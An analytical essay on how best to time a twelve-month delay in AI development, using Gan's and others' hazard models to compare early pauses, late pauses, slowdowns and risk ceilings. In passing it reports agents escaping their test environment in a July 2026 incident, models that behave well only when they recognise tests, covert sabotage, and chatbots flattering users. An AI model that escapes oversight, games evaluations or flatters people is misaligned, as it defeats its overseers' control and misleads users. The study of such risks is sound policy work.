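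People can also use a late pause to learn how dangerous a system is. In another version of the model, they don't know the risk when AGI arrives, and they run a new test each time safety work reduces it by another 20 percent. A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. A system with an 80 percent risk usually fails, but systems with risks of 10 and 20 percent both usually pass, so it is hard to tell them apart by testing. The best policy is to launch sooner after passes and wait longer after failures, which people can't do if they fix the length of the pause in advance.

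### How close is too close?

Stronger AI does safety research faster but may also be more dangerous to use. Kwa illustrates this with three successive AI systems. The first makes research 10 times as fast and carries a 0.2 percent annual risk of catastrophe. The second makes it 20 times as fast with a 1 percent annual risk, and the third makes it 40 times as fast with a 5 percent annual risk. The table applies these figures to a task that would take 20 years without AI.

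| Research speed | Risk per year | Time needed | Risk over that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.2% | 2 years | 0.4% |
| 20 times | 1% | 1 year | 1% |
| 40 times | 5% | 6 months | 2.5% |

If people have as long as they need, the weakest of the three systems is safest, because each step up doubles the speed of the work but multiplies the yearly risk by five. If they have only twelve months, the best choice depends on how much the extra work lowers the later risk. Under logarithmic returns, each doubling of the work lowers that risk by the same amount. Moving from the first system to the second is worthwhile if that amount is more than 0.8 percentage points, and moving from the second to the third is worthwhile if it is more than 4. If a doubling lowers the risk by 2 points, the second system is the best place to pause.

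Kwa's figures are invented and cover only the danger during the research, but they illustrate why the last possible moment may not be the best time for it, even if research is fastest then. Gan's calculation of the best start date for a single pause involves the same trade-off. Kwa would also try to avoid the trade-off by making AI faster without making it more dangerous, for example with training data that speeds up alignment research while preserving the model's alignment.

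AI might also become dangerous before it speeds up safety research much. There would then be no productive late period to save time for, so people would have to pause early. Kwa thinks current evidence mostly rules this out, because models have improved at programming and mathematics faster than they have become worse at following their developers' intentions or better at covert sabotage. Both trends would have to break suddenly for a model to become dangerous before it doubled the speed of research.

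A reader still thought that early danger was the most likely case. The reader argued that the fact that current models aren't dangerous shows little about a future model that could double the speed of the most important research. Kwa agreed that the evidence is incomplete, since researchers lack good tests of alignment and research judgement. Kwa would reconsider if models stopped improving in research judgement while their misbehaviour became more frequent or more serious.

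The hacking incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 complicates Kwa's view. The agents that escaped their test environment were already useful for research, so dangerous behaviour and useful help appeared at about the same time. But the incident was far from a catastrophe, and a single case can't establish a trend.

### Work that AI may not speed up

Dai expects AI to help much more in some fields than in others. Developers train AI with huge amounts of data or with fast, easily obtained feedback, such as whether a program runs. Philosophy and long-term strategy have neither, and nobody understands well what makes philosophical reasoning succeed. A late pause might therefore begin with AI that greatly accelerates mathematics, programming and the manipulation of people, but not the philosophical and strategic thinking that a good outcome may require.

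AI could even slow that thinking down. It may get better at making plausible arguments than correct ones, and it may persuade people that their own bad ideas are good. Dai sees early signs of this in chatbots that flatter their users or encourage delusions. People currently have only their own judgement to measure progress in philosophy, and exploiting that judgement may be easier for AI than making progress.

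Davidson replied that he expects AI to speed up philosophy and strategy less than mathematics and programming, but more than science and technology. Philosophy needs only thinking, which AI can supply in large amounts, and doesn't have to wait for experiments as science does. He agreed that AI would not speed up philosophy at all if models couldn't do philosophy properly, but thought they had been fairly good at it so far.

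The main disagreement is over whether more thinking helps when nobody can reliably check the result. If Dai is right, a month of delay close to dangerous AI is no better for such problems than an early one, and it is worse if AI misleads the people working on them. Dai would therefore pause early to make AI better at these problems, but Davidson doubts that today's systems are capable enough for that.

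Alignment researchers can measure whether a new training method reduces known misbehaviour in a test. It is much harder to check an argument that a system smarter than its judges will stay safe in situations those judges have never seen.

### How much research AI does in 2026

Figures from OpenAI and Anthropic confirm part of the case for having research time late, close to dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), its own account from September, OpenAI names an automated AI researcher as its next goal.

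At the same time, OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". Gear Live (2026) points out that the company defined this milestone and measured its own success. The milestone covers well-defined tasks under human direction, including ones that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher who used coding agents was spending more than $600 a day on them, and the top tenth more than $7,000.

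Agents help more with some stages of research than others. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes how OpenAI sorted its agents' work into six stages, from choosing a research direction to communicating the findings. Between January and August, researchers used agents more for programming and experiments, but still rarely used them for high-level planning. According to The Rundown AI, humans had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, and OpenAI's success rates leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Each researcher also ran more experiments, but computing power grew too, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

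OpenAI's figures cover AI research in general, which includes making models more capable. Anthropic has also tested its models directly on safety research, by asking them to propose and test hypotheses about an open problem. The models had about as much time as two human researchers, five to seven days. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent.

AI therefore already does a lot of research when people set the task and can measure the result. This supports Kwa's expectation that AI will do most of the safety work during a late pause, but AI rarely does high-level planning, which fits Dai's worry about work that is hard to check. A pause in late 2026 would also begin with far more research help from AI than one after GPT-4 would have, so Davidson's low opinion of that earlier pause doesn't settle whether to wait longer now.

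### Does faster research favour a single late pause?

Faster research at the end isn't enough to justify putting the whole delay there. The best timing also depends on transfer, meaning how much of what researchers learn from one AI system still helps protect against later, stronger ones.

The earlier illustration with three levels of AI shows why. Suppose d months at either of the first two levels produce d months of work, while d months at the last level produce 10d months of work because AI helps. The benefit again grows with the logarithm of the work, and people have twelve months to distribute. The table compares an even split with a single pause at the last level, under different assumptions about transfer.

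| Assumption | Gain from 4, 4 and 4 months | Gain from 0, 0 and 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Each level has its own problems, and all matter equally | 5.24 | 4.11 |
| All levels share the same problems, with full transfer | 3.22 | 4.11 |
| Only the last level's problems matter, with no transfer | 3.04 | 4.11 |

If each level has its own problems, splitting the delay evenly improves safety more than concentrating it at the last level, even though research is ten times as fast there. AI quickly solves the problems accessible at that level, so further months add little. The best plan spends 3.4, 3.4 and 5.2 months at the three levels, only 1.2 months more at the last level than the even split.

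The single pause produces more safety in the other two cases. With full transfer, researchers can work on the same problems at any time, so they should work on them when they are fastest. If only the last level matters and no earlier work transfers to it, that work is wasted.

People disagree about how much early safety research applies to more capable systems. The participant who proposed adding two years to a fast takeoff warned that earlier alignment work might not carry over well enough, because capabilities could rise so quickly that experience with weaker systems stops being a good guide. Giving AI open-ended tasks whose results humans cannot check might also cause new problems.

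In another online exchange, one commenter was more optimistic than the other participant that current alignment research would help with powerful AI. Partly for that reason, the commenter put more weight on the total time available and less on time with powerful models. Neither of them measured how much current research carries over to powerful AI.

A company can reuse a training method on its next model, even if it has to run the training again. The method may fail on that model, for example because the stronger model recognises the tests and behaves well only during them. If methods often fail on new models, researchers need time with each generation to find out which ones still work.

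## If there is one pause, when does it reduce risk most?

A late pause may give researchers better AI to work with, but a more dangerous system is running during the pause, and it can't reduce any earlier danger. Gan models these effects for a single twelve-month pause at any point in the takeoff period. In the basic version of the model, the best time to pause is the very beginning, when AI has only just automated software engineering. Waiting helps noticeably only if two conditions both hold: stronger AI makes safety research more productive, and much of what researchers learn early stops being useful.

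### How the model works

The model follows one developer through the takeoff period. At full speed, the developer puts 50 percent of its compute K into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. If x is the share for capability research, capability F rises from 0 to 1 at this speed:

speed = φ(F) · (xK)^½

Here φ(F) is how productive research is with AI of capability F.

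Safety research builds up a stock of safety knowledge, S. Gan measures S by its effect on danger, which is multiplied by e^(−S), so adding 0.69 to S halves the danger from every later system. The safety yield is the amount that a month of research adds to S. In the scenario, the yield is 0.086 when safety research gets 5 percent of compute, so a month of research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger.

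Half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, for example because developers learn from the models their customers use. The other half grows with the square root of safety research's share of compute. If developers move all their research compute to safety during a pause, that share rises from 5 to 55 percent, but they learn only 2.16 times as fast.

The hazard is the chance per month of a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet:

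hazard = [h(F) + k(F) · speed] · e^(−S)

The term h(F) is the state hazard, the danger of having AI of a given capability in operation. A model that runs for a year has twice as many chances to escape its developers' control as one that runs for six months. The term k(F) · speed is the step hazard, the danger of moving to a stronger AI whose behaviour nobody knows yet. The total step hazard depends on how far capability rises, regardless of how long that takes. Gan compares the two hazards to those of climbing a mountain, where each day at high altitude is dangerous and so is each stretch of the ascent.

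Suppose a model carries a state hazard of 1 percent a month, and moving to its successor carries a step hazard of 5 percent in total. If developers move on after three months, the hazards add up to 8 percent. If a year-long pause extends the wait to fifteen months, they add up to 20 percent without safety progress. The pause postpones the step hazard and adds state hazard, so it reduces risk only if safety research in the meantime lowers the hazards enough to offset the longer wait. This assumes that development after the pause goes no faster than it would have without one, although growing compute could speed it up.

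If the hazards over the whole period add up to H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a probability of 75 percent corresponds to H = 1.386.

### Judgements and assumptions behind the numbers

Besides the 18-month takeoff period, Gan takes two risk estimates from the AI Futures Project. The group puts the chance of catastrophe at 75 percent if development goes at full speed, and thinks strict regulation could reduce it to around 40 percent. It is highly uncertain about both the speed of the takeoff and the difficulty of alignment, and offered these figures "for the sake of example".

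Gan assumed most of the rest, including how compute grows and how it is divided. At full speed, state hazard and step hazard each make up half of the danger at every date. Three-quarters of the total danger comes in the last three months, when capability passes through the upper half of its range. The hazard rises from 0.005 a month at the start to 1.2 a month at the end. If it stayed at 1.2, the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be about 70 percent.

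The most important number is the safety yield, which nobody has measured. Gan derived it by treating the fall from 75 to 40 percent as the effect of a twelve-month pause at the start, with the usual 5 percent of compute going to safety research. The AI Futures Project had in mind a different policy, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government limits it. The model is therefore not evidence that an early pause would help a great deal, because Gan assumed that it would. It can be used to compare other start dates if an early pause does help that much.

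### What a month of pause is worth

Suppose developers pause for a month and then continue exactly as they would have, one month late. Let m be the safety knowledge that researchers add during the month, A the total hazard still ahead, and w the monthly hazard from the current AI while everyone waits. The added knowledge lowers all later hazard by about the fraction m, which saves m times A. The wait costs w. The value of the month is the difference:

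value = mA − w

A pause at the start of the takeoff period initially reduces the total hazard by 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117, per month. As researchers learn during a longer pause, the danger ahead and the danger of waiting shrink in the same proportion, so each further month is worth 8.3 percent less than the one before but still reduces the hazard. Twelve months are worth about 7.5 times the initial monthly value and reduce the total hazard from 1.386 to 0.511, which gives the 40 percent risk that Gan started from.

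In this version of the model, if the first month of a pause is worth taking, so is every other month in the budget. The best choice is therefore either a single pause of the full twelve months or no pause.

The table applies the formula to later dates. The values after the first row follow from Gan's equations, assuming 5 percent of compute goes to safety research throughout. Without a pause, the risk is 75 percent.

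| Month the pause starts | Hazard ahead (A) | Saved by a month of learning (mA) | Danger of waiting (w) | Value of the month | Risk with a twelve-month pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 | 40% |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 | 52% |
| 15.1 (half the range) | 1.040 | 0.090 | 0.053 | 0.036 | 67% |
| 16 | 0.914 | 0.079 | 0.088 | −0.009 | 77% |
| 17 (three-quarters) | 0.661 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 | 90% |

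A pause reduces risk less if it starts later, for two reasons. Developers have already faced some of the danger that new knowledge could have reduced, and the AI they have to keep running during the pause is more dangerous. The benefit of a twelve-month pause falls to zero if it starts at month 15.9. Starting it after that makes a catastrophe more likely than not pausing.

How developers use their compute changes this date by only about a month. A month of pause is worth taking until month 16.7 if they move their research compute to safety, and until month 14.8 if they use all their compute to serve customers.

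The value of a pause also depends on how the danger is divided between state and step hazard. If it were all state hazard, the value would reach zero sooner, at month 14.8. If it were all step hazard, waiting would carry no danger and a pause would help at any date, though still most at the start.

Whether an early pause reduces risk also depends much less on the unknown safety yield, m. A month of pause is worthwhile if m is greater than w/A. At the start, m only has to exceed 0.0017, so a pause would still reduce risk if Gan's figure were fifty times too high. At month 12, the figure could be about six times too high. At month 17, a pause would reduce risk only if researchers learned more than three times as fast as Gan assumes, which they couldn't do even with all of the developer's compute.

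### The same rule in Binder's model

Binder's 2021 model addresses the simpler question of how long to wait before launching a superintelligent system. In the model, humanity faces a constant background risk of extinction from causes such as nuclear war or engineered pandemics, and a safe system would end that risk. Research gradually makes the launch safer, but each year of waiting adds another year of background risk. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the model's best launch time is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard rate.

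Let q be the chance that a launch now would be safe and r the background risk per year. The chance of a good outcome is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by q at that time. Waiting another year raises this product if q grows by a fraction larger than r that year. If research reduces the launch risk by 10 percent of its current level each year and the background risk is 0.1 percent a year, people should launch once the launch risk has fallen to about 1 percent. With a background risk of 1 percent a year, they should accept a launch risk of about 9 percent.

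Gan's rule has the same form. If a launch carries a hazard of A and research removes a fraction m of it each year, then q grows by the proportion mA each year, so waiting is worthwhile as long as mA is greater than r. In Binder's model, the danger of waiting comes from outside AI and doesn't depend on what developers have built, while in Gan's it comes from the AI already in operation and rises steeply as capability grows. Binder's model therefore gives the length of the wait before a launch, but not the level of capability at which to stop.

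Gan leaves out other causes of extinction, but including them would hardly affect the choice of date. A background risk of 0.1 percent a year would add less than 0.0001 to the monthly danger of waiting, and the amount would be the same whenever the twelve-month pause took place.

### When a later start is better

The calculation so far assumes that safety research has the same yield at every level of capability and that its results transfer fully. Gan relaxes both assumptions. In one variant, the safety yield triples between the start and the end of the takeoff period. In another, knowledge loses half its value over the same range. The table shows how much a twelve-month pause lowers the probability of catastrophe, which is 75 percent without a pause. The calculation now assumes that developers move their research compute to safety during the pause.

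| Safety yield | Transfer across the takeoff period | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk with the best start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Full | At once | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | Full | At once | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Constant | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

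In the basic case, a pause that starts at once lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent. A tripled yield alone doesn't change the best start date. Half transfer alone moves it by two months, but that lowers the risk by only 0.03 points. When both apply, the best pause starts at month 9.2 and leaves a risk of 27 percent, compared with 30 percent if it starts at once.

Gan's equations show why neither change is enough by itself. By month 9.2, capability has covered only 18 percent of its range, and a yield that triples by the end has risen by 22 percent. With full transfer, twelve months of research at the start remove 89 percent of the danger from every later system. Waiting for the better yield raises this only to 93 percent, and in the meantime developers go through about 6 percent of the total full-speed danger without the protection of the pause. This adds more danger than the extra 4 points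 remove.

With half transfer and a constant yield, a pause at the start removes only 67 percent of the danger from the last and most dangerous system, because half of the knowledge has lost its value by then. Starting at month 9.2 avoids some of that loss and raises the figure to 72 percent, which is again too little to outweigh the early danger. When the yield also rises, the two gains multiply. The later pause then leaves 39 percent more useful knowledge at the end of the takeoff period and removes 79 percent of the last system's danger, which is enough to outweigh the early danger.

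How much knowledge transfers matters more here than when the pause starts. Losing half of the knowledge raises the risk after an immediate pause from 15 percent to about 30 percent. Choosing the best start date lowers the risk by only 3 percentage points, even with a tripled yield.

Davidson's guess that a late pause would do ten times as much good implies a much steeper rise than a tripling. If the yield grows tenfold over the takeoff period, while the danger at each point of the full-speed path stays the same, the same equations give a best start of about month 6 with full transfer, which leaves a risk of 13 percent instead of 15. With half transfer, the best start is about month 10, which leaves 21 percent instead of 30.

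The best date also moves later if safety research is weaker at the start, because an early pause then leaves more risk that a later pause could remove. If the yield starts at a quarter of Gan's and rises tenfold, with full transfer, the best date is about month 12. Pausing then leaves a risk of 50 percent instead of 56 percent.

These cases all assume that the yield rises smoothly. Bostrom's argument for a late pause instead relies on a sudden burst of safety progress once AGI exists, which would make time at that level far more valuable than it would be if the yield rose smoothly.

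The AI Futures Project prefers a late delay because going too quickly is riskier late in the takeoff period, and because smarter AI can by then help with alignment and governance. In Gan's model, only the second reason favours a late pause. Greater danger later makes safety knowledge more valuable, but researchers can gain that knowledge earlier, as long as it still applies when the danger comes.

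### How a risk ceiling limits the choice of date

So far the aim has been to minimize total risk. A government might also set a risk ceiling, which limits how much risk developers may create in any one month. The AI Futures Project gives the example of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. It calls this enormously high compared with aviation, where the US regulator allows at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

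Gan uses a ceiling on the hazard of 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. If development continues at full speed, the hazard exceeds this ceiling from month 13.1. A pause meets the ceiling only if the hazard stays below it before, during and after the pause. A pause can fail because it starts after the hazard has already passed the ceiling, or because it comes so early that too little of the knowledge gained during it remains when the strongest systems arrive.

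The next table shows which start dates pass for a twelve-month pause if the yield triples and half of the knowledge carries over.

| Ceiling (hazard per month) | Start dates that keep to it | Best of these | Fall in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.049 | None | | |
| 0.15 | Months 13.5 to 15.8 | Month 13.5 | 43.2 points |
| 0.30 | Months 8.5 to 16.7 | Month 9.2 | 47.9 points |
| 0.50 | Months 0 to 17.2 | Month 9.2 | 47.9 points |

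With the strictest ceiling, a pause at the start would have to last 35.5 months to keep the last systems under it. With a ceiling of 0.15, developers have to wait until month 13.5 to pause, when research is productive enough and most of the capability gains that would erode the knowledge are closer in time. But pausing then leaves a total risk of 32 percent, compared with 27 percent for the best date without a ceiling.

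A monthly limit can therefore increase the total hazard, because it caps the hazard in each month but not the sum over all months. The limit of 0.049 is also a weak guarantee. If the hazard stayed at that limit for all 30 months of development, including a year's delay, the chance of a catastrophe would be 77 percent.

### Learn, then replay

Under some conditions, developers can keep to the strict ceiling if they continue to put a large share of their compute into safety after the pause. Gan calls this policy "learn-then-replay". For the first twelve months, the developer puts all its compute into safety research and capability stays constant. The developer then follows the original full-speed path, one year late.

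Compute quadruples during that year. Research speed depends on the amount of compute, not its share, so the developer can now repeat the original path with 12.5 percent of its compute instead of 50 percent. It puts the other 87.5 percent into safety research, leaving none for customers until the takeoff period ends at month 30.

With a constant yield and full transfer, this policy leaves a 2 percent risk of catastrophe. The simple pause at the start, with the same start date and length, leaves 15 percent. The risk is lower under this policy because the developer does much more safety research, both during the pause and after it. Gan estimates that customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. In another version, the developer learns for 7.5 months and then gives 40 percent of its compute to safety and 39 percent to customers. This leaves a risk of 8 percent, but customers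 lose only 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

A policy can stay within both the ceiling and the twelve-month limit only if safety research is productive enough. Without safety knowledge, the state hazard of the last system would be 2.82 a month, 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all compute in safety research, so they would need at least 17.2 of the 30 months available.

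If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can work because there isn't enough time. Learn-then-replay needs at least 69 percent of the assumed productivity, because the developer also has to use some compute for capability research. If only half of the knowledge carries over, it needs 107 percent, so it would break the ceiling even if research were exactly as productive as Gan assumes. Like a simple early pause, learn-then-replay depends on early knowledge staying useful.

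### Does the result survive other assumptions?

A slower takeoff leaves the basic result unchanged. When Gan doubles the full-speed takeoff period to 36 months, an immediate pause is still best with full transfer, whether or not the yield triples. Half transfer alone now moves the best start to month 21.3, for a gain of about one point. With half transfer and triple the yield, the best start moves to month 26.1, when capability has covered only 26 percent of its range. A pause then lowers the risk by 50.0 points, compared with 43.8 for starting at once. The AI Futures Project's median forecasts for the takeoff period run from 9 to 18 months, so 36 months is a slow case.

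The result depends much more on what happens after the takeoff period. Gan stops counting danger once AI outperforms top experts, assuming that such an AI, if people still control it, can help align its successors. In Gan's most severe alternative, the last system stays in operation, and its state hazard falls only as safety research continues. About five-sixths of the danger then comes after the takeoff period.

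If the danger continues after the takeoff, knowledge from a late pause still reduces it, so the exact date of the pause matters less. With 5 percent of compute in safety research and a constant yield, Gan's equations imply that an immediate pause leaves a risk of 39 percent. A pause halfway through the capability range leaves 45 percent, and one at month 17 leaves 55 percent. If the danger ended with the takeoff, those last two pauses would leave 67 and 90 percent.

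If the yield also triples, a later start is better even with full transfer. The best date is then around month 13, with a risk of 34 percent instead of 39. Someone who expects AI to remain dangerous long after it surpasses human experts therefore has a stronger reason to wait than Gan's basic scenario suggests.

The 75 percent risk at full speed matters less for timing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, treats it as the upper end of a range and also uses 25 percent, one forecasting group's estimate for an AI takeover by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers have found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent. A lower figure shrinks the danger ahead and the danger of waiting in the same proportion, so the best start date stays the same but the pause has a smaller benefit. If the risk at full speed is 25 percent, an immediate twelve-month pause lowers it to about 3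 percent, a fall of 22 points, compared with 60 points if the risk is 75 percent.

Gan's main model also leaves out the danger from a rival's AI. Its twelve-month limit represents only the time a rival needs to catch up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a rival country that starts six months behind, never pauses and learns about safety half as fast. The danger from both countries ends when either one completes the takeoff. If both race, the risk of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for twelve months and moves its research compute to safety, the risk falls to 29 percent, so most of the pause's benefit remains.

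A risk ceiling does much worse against this rival. It lowers the risk posed by the leader's own AI from 75 to 65 percent but raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent. The ceiling slows the leader late in the takeoff period, when the rival can catch up using AI that is highly capable and less safe. A single late pause would also give the rival time to catch up with a highly capable leader, which may be another reason to pause early.

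## Does a pause or a steady slowdown of the same length leave less risk?

In Gan's basic scenario, the best single pause comes at the start of the takeoff period. Many people who want to delay dangerous AI would rather not pause at all. They argue that researchers learn to control AI by building slightly stronger systems and correcting what goes wrong, which they can't do during a pause.

### Learning from small steps

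In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose argued that nobody gets a complex system right at the first attempt, so developers have to repeatedly observe how an AI behaves and correct it. To do this, they need a system in which they can find faults, and enough time to fix them before a much stronger system arrives.

Belrose thought developers could already align GPT-4 fairly well, so a pause that limited researchers to models of that strength would have left them few faults to discover. A very fast takeoff would leave no time to work on faults, because the new AI may be smarter than its developers and all their trusted AI systems put together. The safest course on this view is between the two, with each generation only modestly stronger than the last and developers using the well-tested previous generation to help align it.

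Belrose also thinks alignment and capability research are almost inseparable. When developers began training language models on human ratings of their answers, the models became both more useful and better behaved. Holding back one might therefore hold back the other.

In 2026, after widely reported alignment failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, a forum contributor used similar reasoning to propose that governments slow AI so that as much progress as was made in 2025 would take five to ten years. The slowdown would start as soon as possible and last until superintelligence arrived, so nobody would have to pick the right moment to stop or resume. *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* adds that an immediate hard stop is unattractive to developers and suggests that they coordinate a step-by-step slowdown instead.

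Twelve months of delay can't sustain a slowdown this severe for the whole 18-month takeoff period. If progress runs at a fifth of its normal speed, each month's worth of progress takes four extra months, so twelve months of delay cover only three months' worth of progress. At a tenth of normal speed, they cover about six weeks' worth. Someone would still have to choose when to begin the slowdown, as with a pause. Spreading the twelve months over the whole takeoff period would make it only 1.67 times as long.

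That mild slowdown gives researchers little extra feedback on the strongest systems. It extends the time spent in the upper half of Gan's capability range from three months to five. If training, testing and fixing a model takes three months, researchers can complete only one round in those five months, the same as at full speed. A late pause gives them fifteen months in the upper half, enough for five rounds. But they would spend most of those rounds on nearly the same system, and Belrose argues that the next system may have faults the current one lacks.

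Belrose argued against a pause by comparing it with no delay, not with a slowdown of equal length. She also put the risk of catastrophe from failed alignment at only 1 to 2 percent, so she would expect less benefit from any delay than people who put it at 75 percent.

### What supporters of a pause reply

One critic of the 2026 plan answered that a pause offers the same benefits, because governments can end it and let capability rise slowly if researchers find that they need stronger AI to make progress. This is true, but if the total delay is fixed, the months that pass before researchers find this out are no longer available for slowing the later rise.

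A common objection to a pause is that no one will know when it is safe to resume. The critic also argued that people who keep building stronger AI face the same question at every step, and that the only extra evidence they get is that they are still alive.

That overstates the point, because developers can also see failures short of catastrophe. OpenAI learned something from its agents' escape in July 2026 that it might not have learned from weaker models. Still, the absence of a catastrophe is poor evidence of safety. An AI with a 5 percent monthly risk of causing one would get through six months without doing so about three times in four.

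As the critic pointed out, choosing the right speed for a slowdown is also difficult. But regulators can correct a wrong speed while some of the allotted delay remains, whereas a full pause at the wrong time uses up all of it. The critic also argued that governments would find a pause simpler to enforce, but that is a separate question from whether a pause or a slowdown leaves less risk.

### Stopping at each level

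Another participant rejected steady progress at any speed. Critics of a pause had compared aligning future AI today with trying to make jetliners safe while airlines still fly turboprops. The participant replied that nobody has made the turboprops safe yet. Researchers have methods that mostly work, but they lack the science to explain why those methods sometimes fail.

The participant therefore wanted developers to stop until experts broadly agreed that they understood the strongest existing AI. Developers would then move up one level and stop again, so capability would rise like a staircase. This plan keeps Belrose's small steps but gives researchers as much time as they need at each one.

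Nobody knows how long researchers would need to understand each level. A total delay of twelve months allows an average of three months at each of four levels. If researchers need a year to understand the first, no delay is left for the other three. To stay within twelve months, regulators would have to end some stops before the experts agreed, and the plan would become a series of short pauses of fixed length.

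### When speed itself is dangerous

A slowdown could also be safer if moving quickly is dangerous in itself. Gan's model doesn't include this effect. Its monthly step hazard is proportional to speed, so the total step hazard of crossing a given range of capability is the same at any speed. In the model, a pause and a slowdown therefore differ only in how much safety knowledge researchers have at each step and in which systems are running during the extra time.

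But danger might rise faster than speed. Developers who make many changes at once have less time to notice a fault before they build on it. Suppose the monthly hazard is k times the square of the speed v. One developer crosses a range of capability in twelve months. Another crosses it twice as fast, in six months, and pauses for the other six:

steady progress: k · v² · 12 = 12kv²

fast progress and a pause: k · (2v)² · 6 = 24kv²

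Both finish on the same date, but the second developer faces twice the step hazard. More generally, if monthly hazard grows with speed to the power p, the total hazard over a given range grows with speed to the power p − 1. Steady progress is therefore safer when p is above 1, and the shape of the delay makes no difference when p is exactly 1. Short bursts are safer when p is below 1, which could happen if much of the danger came from having any training run under way, however ambitious. Nobody has measured p, but Belrose believes that even somewhat sudden progress is much riskier, which implies a value above 1.

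If a 12-month delay is added to an 18-month path, a pause leaves developers working at full speed before and after it, so step hazard doesn't change. An even slowdown reduces their speed to 60 percent, which under the square law lowers step hazard by 40 percent, before counting any new safety knowledge.

State hazard, the risk from AI already in operation, works in the other direction. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) studied technological development in general and found that the pace with the least risk of existential catastrophe is typically above zero if some existing technology is dangerous. Progress can bring technical solutions, and it makes people richer and more willing to pay for safety. In an earlier version, they also stressed that faster progress shortens the time spent at each level of technology.

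A passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) describes a hazard that rises more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. Faster growth then makes the transitions more dangerous, so growth can be too fast. But as long as there is any state hazard, the safest pace is still above zero.

A short calculation shows why. Developers moving at speed v spend 1/v months on each unit of capability. If h is the monthly state hazard and the square law holds for step hazard, the total danger per unit is

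h/v + kv

If researchers learned nothing about safety from the extra time, total hazard would be smallest at v = √(h/k), where state hazard and step hazard are equal. Gan assumes that they are equal at full speed throughout the takeoff period, so under the square law, full speed would already be the safest speed. Slowing to 60 percent of full speed would raise state hazard by 67 percent and lower step hazard by 40 percent, increasing the total by 13 percent. So even when haste is dangerous, this slowdown reduces risk only if researchers use the time to make AI safer.

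### The same twelve months in different shapes

Gan doesn't compare a pause and an even slowdown with everything else held equal, but the model's equations can be used to do so. The risks below are calculated from those equations, assuming that 5 percent of compute always goes to safety research, that this research is equally productive at every level and keeps its value, and that step hazard is proportional to speed. The calculation also assumes that development resumes after a pause at the pace it would have had without one.

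| Use of the twelve months | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Pause at the start | 40% |
| Capability research held to 7.7 percent of compute | 47% |
| Even slowdown of the whole path | 54% |
| Pause halfway through the capability range | 67% |
| Four three-month stops, evenly spaced by capability | 71% |
| Slowdown that adds equal time to each part of the range | 75% |
| No delay | 75% |
| Pause three-quarters of the way through the range | 90% |

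The best and the worst uses of the delay are both pauses. How early the extra time comes matters most in this scenario. A pause leaves less risk than an even slowdown if it starts before about month 12.5, and more if it starts later.

In Gan's scenario, the slowdown that adds equal time to each part of the capability range does not reduce risk. Like the plan that looked best when only the benefits of research counted, it gives researchers much more time with strong systems, but the danger of running those systems for longer cancels that benefit. A fivefold slowdown of only the upper half of the range uses almost the same amount of delay and leaves a risk of 86 percent. If developers moved the compute they saved on capability research to safety, the risk would be 66 percent, still far more than an early pause leaves.

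By these figures, if governments started a pause at a random date in the takeoff period, the risk would average about 53 percent, almost the same as with an even slowdown. A slowdown therefore spares governments from having to choose the right moment, but this doesn't make it noticeably safer on average than a randomly timed pause. The case for a slowdown is stronger if governments are expected to act only once AI is visibly dangerous, since their pauses would then tend to come late.

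Early time has such an advantage partly because Gan assumes that early research keeps its value. The next table shows what happens when that assumption changes. In the second row, the safety yield triples over the takeoff period and only half of the knowledge survives to the end. The last column applies the square law. The danger at each point of the full-speed path is the same in every case.

| Safety research | Pause at the start | Even slowdown, hazard proportional to speed | Even slowdown, hazard proportional to speed squared |
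|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yield, full transfer | 40% | 54% | 48% |
| Yield triples, half transfer | 52% | 55% | 50% |

The even slowdown leaves less risk than the early pause only when late research is more productive, early research loses value and speed is especially dangerous. Even then, the difference is about 3 percentage points. People who accept Belrose's argument probably believe all three conditions hold, and they could add that new systems bring new problems, which would make early research lose even more value.

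Safety effort affects the result more than the shape of the delay does. If developers move all the compute they save on capability research to safety throughout the takeoff period, the first row changes to 5 percent for the early pause and 11 percent for the slowdown with hazard proportional to speed. When the saved compute goes to customers instead, 40 and 54 percent remain.

### Six rules a regulator could use

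Gan compares six rules that regulators could write. Five are set to use twelve months of delay, and the sixth, a safety floor, moves compute from customers to safety research without causing any delay. The ranges below come from ten versions of the safety technology, which vary in how productive safety research is, how well its results transfer, whether it also makes AI more capable, and whether danger continues after the takeoff period. In each version, Gan adjusts each of the five delaying rules separately so that it uses the full twelve months.

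| Rule | Fall in risk, main scenario | Range across ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Compute floors: guaranteed shares for customers and safety research | 58.6 points | 15 to 71 |
| Pause, with research compute moved to safety | 54.8 points | 21 to 68 |
| Safety floor, with no delay | 29.1 points | 7 to 44 |
| Pause, with all compute serving customers | 12.3 points | 6 to 17 |
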